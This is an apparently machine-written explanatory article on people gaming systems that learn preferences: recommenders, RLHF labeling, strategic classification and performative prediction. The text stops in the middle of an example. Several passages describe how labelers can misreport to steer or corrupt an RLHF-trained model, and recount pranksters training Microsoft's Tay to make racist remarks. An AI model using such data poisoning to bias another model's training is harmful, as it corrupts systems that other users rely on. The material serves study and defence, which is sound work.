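# Strategic humans gaming the systems that learn their preferences

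## What counts as gaming a system that learns preferences?

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that estimates what people want from evidence of their choices. Streaming services, social networks, chatbots and some robots depend on it because nobody can write down everything a person likes. A *report* is a piece of this evidence, such as a star rating, a choice between two answers, a click, the number of seconds somebody spent on a video, or a demonstration of a task. The *learner* is the system that turns reports into a model or a decision, including the rule it follows to do so.

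Some people who know or guess how a learner uses their reports misstate their preferences to change what it does. This is called a *strategic misreport*. Economists studied the problem long before computer scientists did, in voters who back a candidate they like less than another and bidders who hide how much they would pay. Most of the vocabulary comes from their work on mechanism design, the study of how to write rules for people who may have reason to lie.

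### How learners infer preferences

A recommender system uses a log of past behaviour to choose which posts, songs or products to show a user. The survey *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) distinguishes explicit signals in this log, such as ratings, likes and reviews, from implicit ones, such as clicks, views and purchases. Large platforms rely on behavioural signals. The usual reasons, according to *Agentic AI* (2026), are that these signals arrive in greater volume, avoid the question of what three stars means, and record what users do instead of what they say. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, a description updated in June 2026, says that Facebook predicts how long a user will look at a post and whether they will like it, share it or take a screenshot of it. The inputs include the seconds that the user spent on earlier posts, by topic,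 so time spent on a post out of irritation counts too. Instagram's main feed uses similar predictions to score and rank about 500 posts, according to Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the systems behind chatbots, on people's opinions of their answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the basic recipe. Developers start from a model that can follow instructions. They collect comparisons in which a person, the *labeler*, picks the better of two answers, and they use the comparisons to fit a *reward model*, which gives any answer a score. Then they train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The usual link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley-Terry model. If answers $i$ and $j$ have scores $r_i$ and $r_j$, the probability that a labeler prefers $i$ is

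$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}.$$

Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 means that $i$ wins half the time, a gap of 1 means that it wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88%. To fit the scores, developers look for the values that make the comparisons they collected most probable. If labelers chose answer A over answer B in 75 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting gap is $\ln(75/25)$, or about 1.10. If ten of the other 25 choices had gone to A instead, the gap would be $\ln(85/15)$, or about 1.73, whether those ten labelers had changed their minds or lied.

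In apprenticeship learning, a robot learns from an expert's demonstrations, which suits tasks that people find easier to perform than to specify. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) give the example of driving, where people trade off many things at once and could hardly say how much weight they give each one. They assume that the expert maximises a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, which for a driver might be speed, lane and distance from the next car. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for weights under which the demonstrated behaviour would have been optimal, and the robot then acts on those weights. The method may never recover the expert's true weights, but Abbeel and Ng prove that the robot will perform nearly as well as the expert, judged by the expert's own reward. The guarantee is only as good as the demonstration,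 because the robot will also closely imitate behaviour that the expert puts on for effect.

The standard versions of these methods assume that a person's behavior depends on the person and the item they are shown, not on the algorithm that chose the item. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) call this assumption exogeneity in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*. Their counterexample is a Facebook user who finds a post interesting but doesn't click on it, because one click might bring many similar posts. They call users naive if they respond to each item as though no algorithm were learning from the response. Strategic users also consider how their response will affect later recommendations. The log records no click both when a strategic user likes the post but avoids clicking and when a naive user doesn't like it.

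### Best responses and strategyproof rules

Three people share a speaker and want its volume at 2, 5 and 8. Each reports a preferred volume to a learning system, which sets the speaker to the mean. If all three are honest, the volume is 5. If the person who wants 8 reports 17 instead, the mean of 2, 5 and 17 is 8, so that person gets the volume they wanted.

A person's *utility* is a number that measures how good the learner's decision is for them. In this example, it can be minus the distance between the chosen setting and their preferred one. If all three people are honest, their utilities are −3, 0 and −3. If the third person lies, they become −6, −3 and 0. *Social welfare*, the sum of the utilities, falls from −6 to −9 because the liar gains 3 and the other two lose 3 each.

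The report of 17 is a *best response*, meaning that no other report would give this person higher utility, given what the others said. It equals three times the desired setting minus the other two reports, or 24 − 7. If the others had said 5 and 8, the best response would have been 11. A *dominant strategy* is a report that is a best response whatever the others say. Nobody has one when the system takes the mean and sets no limit on the numbers. Honesty is a best response only when the other reports average to the person's own ideal. In the example, the person who wants 5 has no reason to lie if the others are honest, but is still worse off when someone else reports 17.

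A limited scale weakens the incentive without removing it. If reports must lie between 0 and 10, the person who wants 8 can report 10 and lift the mean to about 5.67. The person who wants 2 can retaliate with a 0, which brings the setting back to 5, exactly where honesty would have put it. The lies cancel here because the example is symmetrical. The learner still holds false records for two people out of three, and it would go wrong if it used those records for anything else, such as setting the volume when one of them is alone in the room. (The median, the middle report, would have stayed at 5 in the face of a 17 or a 10.)

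A rule is *strategyproof* if no one can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. In symbols, let $f$ be the rule, $u_i$ the utility of person $i$, $t_i$ that person's true preference, $x_i$ any other report they could make, and $x_{-i}$ the reports of everyone else. The rule is strategyproof if

$$u_i\big(f(t_i,x_{-i})\big)\;\ge\;u_i\big(f(x_i,x_{-i})\big)$$

for every person, every possible lie and every combination of other reports. Ties count as passes, so honesty need only be as good as the alternatives. The condition also concerns one person acting alone, and a group that coordinates its lies may still gain. *Incentive-compatible* is the wider term. It covers strategyproof rules and also rules under which honesty is a best choice provided that the others are honest too, which is a weaker promise, since a person who suspects the others of lying may have reason to join them.

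A rule can fail the test by a little or a lot. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes a measure called regret, which is the most a person could gain by lying instead of telling the truth, with the other reports held fixed. For the person who wants 8, the regret was 3. A rule is *approximately strategyproof* if the gain from lying can never exceed a small stated amount, usually written $\varepsilon$.

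These definitions need some care when they move from numerical reports to RLHF. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an honest labeler will sometimes choose the answer they like less, so a single odd choice is not evidence of lying. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines an honest labeler as one who chooses with the probabilities implied by their true reward function, and a strategic labeler as one who chooses with the probabilities implied by a different one. The paper also bases a labeler's utility on the finished model's behaviour, not on the scores inside the reward model. This seems right, because few people who want to change a chatbot's politics care how the reward model scores an answer.

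### Four reasons for the same bad label

Four kinds of labeler might mark the worse of two answers as the better one, and a remedy that works on one kind may be useless on another.

A labeler may misstate their real preference about the outcome in order to steer the finished model, for instance to make it repeat a narrative they favour. Because they care about the outcome, changing the rule that turns labels into outcomes can change how they label. Strategyproof rules are meant for this kind of labeler.

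A labeler who wants the fee for as little work as possible may pick the left-hand answer every time without reading. A strategyproof rule doesn't prevent this, because it only guarantees that answering honestly won't produce a worse model for the labeler, and this labeler cares about avoiding the reading rather than how the model turns out. Checking the work or paying for quality helps. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes two common checks: agreement with "gold" labels that the designers wrote themselves, and agreement between labelers. Either check can also flag an honest labeler with unusual views.

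A saboteur wants the learner to do badly. Incentives do little to help here, because a rule that made honesty the saboteur's best choice would only lead them to ask honestly for the worst outcome. Researchers who study corrupted feedback instead assume that an attacker controls some fraction of the data, and they study how well a learner can do despite this. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore treat this work as separate from their own.

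In practice, steering can be hard to distinguish from sabotage. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it, and within 24 hours a group of pranksters had trained it to make racist remarks. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) analyses what looks like vandalism partly as a conflict between users. The pranksters wanted offensive entertainment, other users did not, and the pranksters got their way by sending many extreme inputs. On that reading, they did much the same as the person who reported 17.

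The last possibility is that the labeler has no settled preference to misstate. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that one labeler rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Such a person wants nothing from the learner and answers because somebody asked. Carelessness can look similar, but the paper also reports that inconsistent ratings persist among labelers who pass attention checks. Stricter supervision is therefore unlikely to fix the inconsistency, though better questions might.

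Asking the same question twice helps tell some of these people apart. Someone without a settled view will often change their answer, while a competent liar will give the same answer both times. A filter that removes inconsistent labelers therefore keeps the strategic ones, whose answers then make up a larger share of the data.

Whether a label is honest also depends on what the labeler was asked to do. Coyne points out that designers may want labelers to apply the designers' own standards, to give evidence about some fact or about the community's views, or to decide with some authority how the system should behave. A labeler who votes for the answer they sincerely prefer is honest if the task was to state a preference, but has misreported if the task was to say which answer best fits company policy.

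### When steering pays

A misreport can benefit the person who makes it only if two conditions hold. The first is that the person's interests differ from the learner's objective or from the interests of other people the learner serves. If a robot serves one person and pursues only that person's goals, the person has good reason to teach it well. They may still exaggerate, as teachers do, to make a point the learner would otherwise miss. Such exaggeration fits the definition of a strategic misreport, but it helps the learner achieve its objective.

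The conflict is easy to produce when a system learns from several people. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) simulated two people who each demonstrated a route across a small grid to a robot that learned from both routes. The squares had three features, which the second person weighted at 0.9, 1 and 0. When the first person cared only about the first feature, which the second person also liked, the second person's best demonstration was the honest one. When the first person cared only about the third feature, to which the second person was indifferent, the second person did better by demonstrating a route they would never have chosen for its own sake.

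A recommender can conflict with a user even when it serves each user separately. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) notes that engagement is an imperfect proxy for what people want, and that behavioural signals over-represent quick, emotional reactions. A user who is tempted to click on content they would rather not be shown therefore has a motive to withhold the click.

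The other condition is that the report can influence the outcome. When a system averages three reports, each person controls a third of the result. When it averages a thousand, on a scale from 0 to 10, someone who wants 8 and reports 10 moves the setting by only 0.002, so they have little reason to exaggerate. A user has far more influence over a personal feed, because their own behaviour is a large part of the evidence it learns from. But having many participants does not always limit the effect of one person's lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which a single labeler, outnumbered by people who all disagree, makes an existing RLHF method produce an almost arbitrarily bad result by claiming a strong preference about a feature that no labeler cares about.

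## How do people respond to a rule they know will judge them?

Typing 17 instead of 8 into a volume control takes no extra effort. Other evidence is harder to fake. Someone who wants to pass for a jazz lover on a music service has to play some jazz, or at least leave it running. *Strategic classification* studies how people change what a learner sees when the change takes money or effort, and how to choose a rule with those changes in mind. Its usual examples are loans, jobs and university places, where a learner judges people instead of serving them. They are still a good place to start because they show clearly what a person gains by responding to a rule and who is worse off when the rule's designer plans for the response.

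### A published rule and a best response

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with the finding that students do better at school when their parents own more books. If a school used the number of books to select students, parents could fill an attic with unread books. The number would then no longer predict much about how students do, even though the parents had not lied or broken any rule.

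The paper models this as a game with two moves. A designer publishes a rule $f$, which gives 1 to the people it accepts and 0 to everyone else. Each person starts with some features $x$, such as the number of books at home, and can change them to $x'$ at a cost $c(x,x')$ that both sides know. If acceptance is worth 1, the best response is

$$\Delta(x)=\arg\max_{x'}\,\big[f(x')-c(x,x')\big].$$

People whom the rule already accepts stay as they are. The others make the cheapest change that will get them accepted, provided that it costs less than 1. (Hardt and colleagues score a rejection as −1, so people in their version will pay up to 2.) Write $h(x)$ for the correct decision about someone with original features $x$. The designer then looks for the rule that maximises

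$$\Pr\big[f(\Delta(x))=h(x)\big],$$

whereas ordinary machine learning maximises $\Pr[f(x)=h(x)]$, as if nobody would react. The game has a single round, with no retraining on the changed data.

Suppose a language school offers an advanced course to people who do well in a test. All scores from 0 to 1 are equally common, and people who score 0.6 or more are good enough for the course. A place is worth 1 to every applicant. Coaching in exam technique teaches no language, but it raises scores and costs 0.5 for each extra 0.1. Nobody will pay more than 1, so nobody will raise their score by more than 0.2.

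If the school sets the cut-off at 0.6, everyone who starts at 0.4 or above gets in, including unqualified applicants who make up a fifth of the whole pool. If it sets the cut-off at 0.8, applicants who start at 0.6 can just afford enough coaching to reach it and weaker ones can't, so the school makes the right decision about everybody. But applicants who start between 0.6 and 0.8 must then buy coaching to get a place they already deserve, and they pay 0.5 each on average. The total spent on coaching is the same under both cut-offs, but the higher one shifts the spending from unqualified applicants to qualified ones.

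The correction works only because faking a higher score costs applicants enough. If coaching cost 2 per unit, applicants could raise their scores by up to 0.5, and the school would need a cut-off of 1.1 on a test with a maximum score of 1. If coaching costs less than 2.5 per unit, no cut-off classifies every applicant correctly. The number of books in a house and clicks are also too easy to fake.

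Most real decisions use many features. Hardt and colleagues' method can handle them if the costs of changing features are *separable*. In the simplest case, this means that every set of features has a score, and the cost of moving to a new set is the difference between the two scores, or nothing if the new score is lower. Everyone who needs to change will then aim for the accepted set with the lowest score. The designer may as well accept every set that scores at least as high, and so only has to choose a cut-off score, which a computer can do quickly from labelled examples. With enough examples, the rule gets as close as the designer likes to the best accuracy possible when people respond to it. On data about spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, the method beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little and the assumed costs were partly wrong.

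Hardt and colleagues prove that for general cost structures, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm can do it unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can always find even a locally optimal rule unless the complexity classes P and PLS coincide. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) constructs an extremely simple class of rules that becomes unlearnable, however much data is available, once people respond to the rule, even with very simple costs.

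### Who pays for the accuracy

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) offers a measure of how the higher cut-off affects qualified people. The *social burden* of a rule is the lowest cost at which a qualified person could get accepted, averaged over all qualified people. With a cut-off of 0.8, half of the school's qualified applicants already score high enough, so their cost is zero. The other half have an average cost of 0.5, so the social burden is 0.25.

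| Cut-off | Who gets in | Correct decisions | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | everyone from 0.4 | 80% | 0 |
| 0.7 | everyone from 0.5 | 90% | 0.0625 |
| 0.8 | everyone from 0.6 | 100% | 0.25 |

Going from 0.6 to 0.7 removes half of the errors with a quarter of the full burden on qualified applicants. Removing the other half adds three times as much burden.

Milli and colleagues prove that some such trade-off is unavoidable under a broad condition, that it takes more effort to look more qualified and none to look less so. Compared with the rule that would be best if nobody responded, any rule that is more accurate once people do respond also has a higher social burden. The most accurate rule has the highest burden of all the rules worth considering. Earlier researchers had mostly studied the two ends of this range, but Milli and colleagues argue for a rule in between in many cases.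 Their example is an aid organisation after a natural disaster. The people who need help are the least able to spend effort on proving it, but the organisation can't ignore gaming, since every false claim uses up aid.

An average can also hide who bears the burden. Suppose a second group of applicants, as large as the first and with the same spread of scores, pays 10 per unit for coaching, perhaps because attending means giving up paid work. They will raise their scores by 0.1 at most, so the right cut-off for them is 0.7, but the school can publish only one cut-off for both groups. At 0.7, it lets in unqualified people from the first group who start between 0.5 and 0.6. At 0.8, it turns away qualified people from the second group who start between 0.6 and 0.7. At 0.75, it makes half as many of each mistake. The share of wrong decisions is 5% in all three cases, so the school can't use overall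 accuracy to choose between these cut-offs.

In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) study a designer who must use one rule for two groups, one of which has higher manipulation costs. They prove that any sensible rule wrongly accepts only people from the low-cost group and wrongly rejects only people from the high-cost group. The proof covers a single score with almost any costs, and many features when the costs are linear.

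Hu and colleagues show that a subsidy intended as a remedy can leave both groups worse off. This could happen at the language school. Suppose the school had set its cut-off at 0.7 because it would rather admit a weak student than reject a good one, and it then offers to pay half of the second group's coaching bills. Both groups now face a cost of 5 per unit, so the school can move the cut-off to 0.8 and make no errors. An applicant from the second group who starts at 0.7 used to get in for nothing and now pays 0.5, even with the subsidy. One who starts at 0.65 used to pay 0.5 and now pays 0.75. Nobody in either group gains, but the school does if it values the better decisions at more than the subsidy costs.

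Milli and colleagues looked for the same kind of gap in 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so a lender that raises its cut-off to guard against gaming adds more to the burden on creditworthy black applicants than on creditworthy white ones. This gap in burden grew as the cut-off rose, whatever cost the researchers assumed for raising a score by one point. They had to assume the cost because the data include people's scores but not what it would have cost to raise them.

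### Gaming and real improvement

So far the applicants have bought coaching that taught them no language. Suppose the same money instead buys proper lessons, so that a higher score means better command of the language. With a cut-off of 0.6, applicants who start between 0.4 and 0.6 study until they reach 0.6, and are then good enough for the course. The lower cut-off now classifies everyone correctly, and the share of applicants who are good enough rises from 40% to 60%. But the scores and abilities the school recorded before it announced any rule would be the same whether applicants buy coaching or lessons, so the school can't tell from those records which cut-off to use.

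Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?*, turned the designer's problem round. They asked how to reward people so that they put their effort into the activities that the designer wants, instead of how to resist their efforts. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, point out that this approach takes for granted that the designer knows which activities lead to improvement, and that this is causal knowledge. Their own definition makes the dependence explicit. Let $Y$ be the quality that the designer cares about, such as skill, and let $Y_f$ be its value after people have responded to the rule $f$. The improvement that the rule produces is

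$$I(f)=\mathbb{E}[Y_f]-\mathbb{E}[Y].$$

If this is positive, the rule encourages improvement. If not, it encourages gaming.

Miller and colleagues give the example of a software company that favours applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. Contributors may be better engineers because contributing improves their skills, or because better engineers are more inclined to contribute. The company's preference will produce better engineers only in the first case.

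They then prove that designing good incentives is at least as hard as working out what causes what. Suppose a method could always find a rule that encourages improvement if one exists. A researcher could take two linked features and use the method to look for a rule that gets people to raise the second, in a scenario where they can directly change only the first. If the first causes the second, such a rule exists (given the mild assumption that some change in a cause raises its effect on average), and the method will find it. If the second causes the first, no rule can work, and the method will report failure. Doing this once for each link would show the direction of them all, which observational data alone generally can't do. Experiments can also show it, but collecting more records of the same kind won't help.

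A rule can encourage real improvement even if it rewards something that doesn't cause that improvement. A test score doesn't cause anyone to know a language, but if studying is the easiest way to raise the score, a rule based on the score alone will still produce people who know the language better. The rule's effect depends on which response is easiest and what that response causes. People can be wrong about both, so *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) includes applicants who don't fully understand the rule or what each of their efforts causes.

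### When people want the right decision

Preference learning fits the open-source example awkwardly. The learner tries to estimate what a person wants, and clicks and ratings are mostly effects of those wants, not causes. Someone who changes their clicks without changing their tastes is therefore gaming, by Miller and colleagues' definition. But the change may still help the learner, because users usually want a recommender to learn their tastes accurately.

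Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, study people who want a correct decision. In the standard model, people want a favourable one, whether or not it is correct. For example, the language school's applicants might hate to sit in a class that is too hard for them, and the test might sometimes be wrong. A good speaker who panicked and scored 0.5 buys a little coaching and reaches 0.6. A weak speaker who guessed well and scored 0.7 makes a few mistakes on purpose in the resit. Both have misrepresented how they would have done on the day, and the school now places both correctly.

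Levanon and Rosenfeld call a learning problem *incentive-aligned* if some rule makes no more mistakes on people who respond to it than the best available rule makes on people who don't respond. Good intentions alone don't guarantee this. In one of their models, each person acts on a hunch about the right answer, and the hunch is wrong with some fixed probability. Hunches that were wrong very often would make matters worse, but in simulated data the incentives were aligned for most error rates.

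A second model resembles a shop that recommends clothes. Its simulated users were based on a dataset in which 290 people each rated 40 of 300 coats. Each simulated user remembered some coats and adjusted their profile so that the published rule would have correctly predicted their opinions of those coats. A learner designed to account for these adjustments did better than a standard one even when users remembered only four coats. The gain reached 6.4% with 24 coats, and 12 were enough for most of it. Those results were for users who adjusted their profiles by the same mathematical criterion that the learner used. The gain was smaller for users with other criteria, at 3.8% with 12 coats.

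The difference gives the shop a reason to explain how its system works, because customers would use the information to correct its mistakes. The language school had a reason to hide its cut-off, since applicants could use it against the school.

The learner still has to use people's help carefully. Standard methods look for a boundary with a wide margin between it and the nearest examples, because such boundaries tend to work well on new people. But anyone who changes to cross a boundary stops as soon as they are over it. Once one person has done this, the margin is zero, so its width can't be used to distinguish good boundaries from bad ones. Levanon and Rosenfeld solve this by measuring the distance to the boundary from where each person started, with an allowance for how far they could move.

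The coat experiment is limited evidence about real recommenders because its users were simulated and the learner had access during training to what they remembered. Levanon and Rosenfeld warn that when a learner has to guess people's private information, errors in predicting their responses can grow until learning fails completely. The model also assumes that the system and the user share a goal, which doesn't hold for a feed that maximises time spent or a chatbot that serves people who disagree.

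### Costs, rules and reasoning in practice

Most of these results assume that the designer knows how hard each change is to make, that people know the rule, and that they respond to it perfectly. The language school example can show what happens when each assumption is false, and several studies have tested these assumptions on people.

How hard it is for people to change their behaviour is easier to assume than to observe. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020; retitled *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* by 2026) measured this difficulty in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. The early stages estimated how participants normally behaved and how hard it was for them to behave differently. The last stage offered rewards under two kinds of decision rule, one from standard machine learning and one that allowed for the measured difficulty. The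 second kind performed better, according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their experiments. A behaviour that predicts less well at first may be the better one to use if it is hard to fake. The result is encouraging, but the estimates required a large experiment, and few designers will have anything comparable.

Keeping the rule secret would be a cheaper defence if people had no idea that it existed. None of the language school's applicants would then buy coaching, and a cut-off of 0.6 would be right for everyone. But people usually have some idea of the rule, and it may be out of date. Suppose applicants remember last year's cut-off of 0.6, and the school has quietly moved to 0.8. Those between 0.4 and 0.6 waste their money on coaching to reach 0.6. Those between 0.6 and 0.8 think they are safe, do nothing, and lose their places. The school is still wrong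 about a fifth of all applicants, as it was before it moved the cut-off, but now its mistake is to reject good ones. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies such people, who respond to a weighted mixture of past rules, and compares how many mistakes a learner makes when it reveals the current rule and when it withholds it.

People also respond to a rule that nobody has announced. In twelve studies with more than 13,000 participants, Görgen, de Bellis and Klesse found that people behave differently when they believe an AI system is assessing them (University of St.Gallen, *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour*, 2025). They try to seem more analytical and less intuitive because they think that is what AI values most (Rotterdam School of Management, 2025). They may be wrong about that. If so, job applicants gain nothing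 by presenting themselves this way, and the employer gets a distorted picture of them.

Even people who know the rule may not respond in the way that benefits them most. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) draws on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses, to argue that people give more weight to what they give up to make a change than to what they gain from it, and so pass up changes that would have been worth making. Whether this helps the designer depends on what the designer expected. If coaching feels twice as expensive as it is, a language school with a cut-off of 0.6 wrongly admits a tenth of applicants instead of a fifth. But a school that had raised its cut-off to 0.8, expecting qualified applicants to pay for coaching to reach it, loses those who score between 0.6 and 0.7.

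In an experiment for *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) asked 100 Americans to advise a relative who was applying to college and had ten hours to prepare. An AI system would score the application on a CV and a cover letter, and for half of the participants also on an interview and a LinkedIn profile. All participants saw an accurate bar chart of how much each part counted. The first four hours spent on any part added 5 points each, the next four added 2.5 each, and any further hours added 1 each, so it was often better to spread the effort.

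When the parts counted about equally, 35 of 52 participants found a best answer, but only 6 of 48 did when the parts counted unequally. Most of the others gave too little time to the part that mattered most, by about two hours out of ten when there were two parts and four hours when there were four parts. In the hardest version, any time spent on the LinkedIn profile was wasted, but 18 of the 24 participants spent some on it. These people were giving advice in a survey that took under six minutes, and they couldn't see the result and try again, so applicants with a real place at stake would probably do better. Some people also learn from one another, such as the romance authors Milli and colleagues mention, who swapped tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's book recommendations.

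Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that people's mistakes in responding to a rule can help or harm its designer. The mistakes can do harm because qualified people may misjudge what counts and fall short, while unqualified people may put in more effort than they needed to and get through. In some cases the designer does worse than it would with perfectly rational applicants, even if it knows about the mistakes and adjusts the rule for them.

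Responding clumsily doesn't help someone who is trying to correct a recommender. The participants had a complete and accurate chart of what counted, which few social feed users have ever seen.

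## What happens when the system keeps learning from people it has influenced?

So far the language school has announced one cut-off and kept to it. But most learning systems retrain as new data arrive, and those data come from people who were responding to the previous rule.

Suppose the school starts with a cut-off of 0.6 and finds out after each test which applicants were really good enough. Those who started between 0.4 and 0.6 have bought coaching and now form a crowd at exactly 0.6. They are unqualified, so the school concludes from its records that the cut-off should be just above the crowd, say 0.61. The next applicants crowd at 0.61, and the school raises the cut-off again. But every increase brings a few more qualified applicants into the crowd. By the time the cut-off reaches 0.7, the crowd consists of people who started between 0.5 and 0.7, and half of them are qualified. Turning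 them away would now cause as many mistakes as letting them in, so the school has no reason to go further. A cut-off of 0.8 would still classify everybody correctly, but the school can't tell that from its records.

### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave a general theory of learners in this position. They call a prediction *performative* if it changes the outcome it forecasts. A bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, for example, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Their main tool is the *distribution map* $\mathcal{D}$. For each possible model $\theta$, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the data that people produce while that model is in use. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss $\ell$ on those data:

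$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ appears twice, because the model both shapes the data and makes the predictions. An *optimal* model has the lowest performative risk. Retraining ignores the first role. It takes the data that people produced under the current model $\theta_t$ and finds the model that fits them best:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

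A model is *stable* if this step returns the same model. The school's cut-off of 0.7 was stable, but the optimal cut-off was 0.8. Strategic classification is the special case in which $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ consists of people's best responses to the rule.

A small example shows how far apart the two can be. A music service chooses how much jazz, $\theta$, to put in its playlists. Listeners' appetite for jazz, $z$, averages $1+0.25\theta$, because people come to like what they hear often. The service earns $\theta z$ and pays $\theta^2/2$ for the music, so its loss is

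$$\ell(z;\theta)=\frac{\theta^2}{2}-\theta z.$$

If appetites were fixed, the best $\theta$ would equal the average $z$. A service that starts with no jazz sees an average appetite of 1 and sets $\theta$ to 1. The average rises to 1.25, so it sets $\theta$ to 1.25, then to 1.3125, and eventually settles at the stable model, $\theta=4/3$. Putting the average appetite, $1+0.25\theta$, into the loss gives the performative risk, $\theta^2/2-\theta(1+0.25\theta)=\theta^2/4-\theta$. The optimal model minimizes this risk at $\theta=2$, where the service makes a profit of 1, compared with 8/9 at the stable model.

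The gap exists because retraining takes the listeners' appetite as fixed, while the optimum takes advantage of the model's influence on that appetite. At $\theta=2$ the average appetite is only 1.5, so the service is playing more jazz than its listeners want in order to make them want more. "Optimal" here means best for the service. Reaching the optimum would also benefit listeners if the loss measured how well they were served, but if it measures profit, they may be better off with a service that merely retrains.

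Perdomo and colleagues' first example suggests that training a model only for accuracy can still reward it for changing people's behavior. The model forecasts a yes-or-no outcome for two groups, and raising a group's forecast makes "yes" more likely in that group. With one choice of numbers, the stable model gives the first group a 75% chance of "yes", and 75% of them say yes. The optimal model gives them 83%, but only 77% say yes. Its forecasts are exaggerated, yet their average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because the exaggeration makes people more predictable.

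Routine retraining can also move a system away from an optimal model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that such a model need not be the best fit to the data it produces. If the music service found the setting of 2 and then retrained as usual, the setting would move to 1.5, then 1.375, and so on back towards 4/3.

Finding the optimum requires some knowledge of how people react. In the jazz example, the service could get this from the first two rounds of retraining. The average was 1 with no jazz and 1.25 with one unit of it, so each unit adds 0.25, and the service could calculate the optimum from that. Ordinary retraining uses only the latest data, so it never makes this comparison. Real reactions are rarely so simple, and Perdomo and colleagues show that performative risk may not be convex, or bowl-shaped, even when the loss itself is easy to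 minimise. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) identify conditions under which it is convex, so that a learner can search for its lowest point directly.

### When retraining settles down

Whether repeated retraining reaches a stable model depends on three quantities. The *sensitivity* $\varepsilon$ limits how much the data can move when the model moves: a change of size $d$ in the model shifts the data by at most $\varepsilon d$. (The measure of the shift is the earth mover's distance, the least total distance that the probability would have to travel to turn one set of data into the other.) The *strong convexity* $m$ of the loss is the least curvature it has around its best point, so a high value means that a small change in the data can't move the best model far. The *smoothness* $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data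 change. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{m}{\beta}.$$

Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/m$. In the jazz example, $m$ and $\beta$ are both 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.25, so the condition holds. Each round removes three quarters of the remaining distance, which falls from 4/3 to 1/3 to 1/12. If a unit of jazz instead raised the average appetite by 1.5, retraining would give 1, 2.5, 4.75 and keep growing without limit.

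Under similar conditions, the distance between any stable model and any optimal one is at most $2L\varepsilon/m$, where $L$ is the most the loss can change per unit change in the data. If the music service can choose any $\theta$ from 0 to 2, $L$ is 2 and the bound is 1, while the actual distance is 2/3. Retraining is therefore a reasonable policy only when people react weakly.

All three conditions matter for convergence. If the loss has no curvature, retraining can swing between extremes forever, however slightly people react. Sudden reactions can also prevent convergence. Suppose a navigation app forecasts the chance of a jam on a bridge. If the forecast is 50% or more, all drivers avoid the bridge and it stays clear. If it is lower, they all take the bridge and it jams. An app that learns from the previous day will alternate between forecasts of 0 and 100%, and every forecast will be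 completely wrong. No stable forecast exists, but a constant forecast of 50% would have a quarter of the squared error. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that sudden reactions are common in practice, although most earlier proofs of convergence assumed they do not occur.

The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. This assumption matters more for strategic misreports. Under it, people may react to the current model, but they have no memory and don't consider how their behaviour will change future models.

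### Refusing a good price

Suppose a seller offers a buyer the same item in two rounds. The buyer values it at 1, but the seller doesn't know this and starts by asking 0.8. If the buyer accepts, the price stays at 0.8. If the buyer refuses, the seller concludes that 0.8 was too much and asks 0.4.

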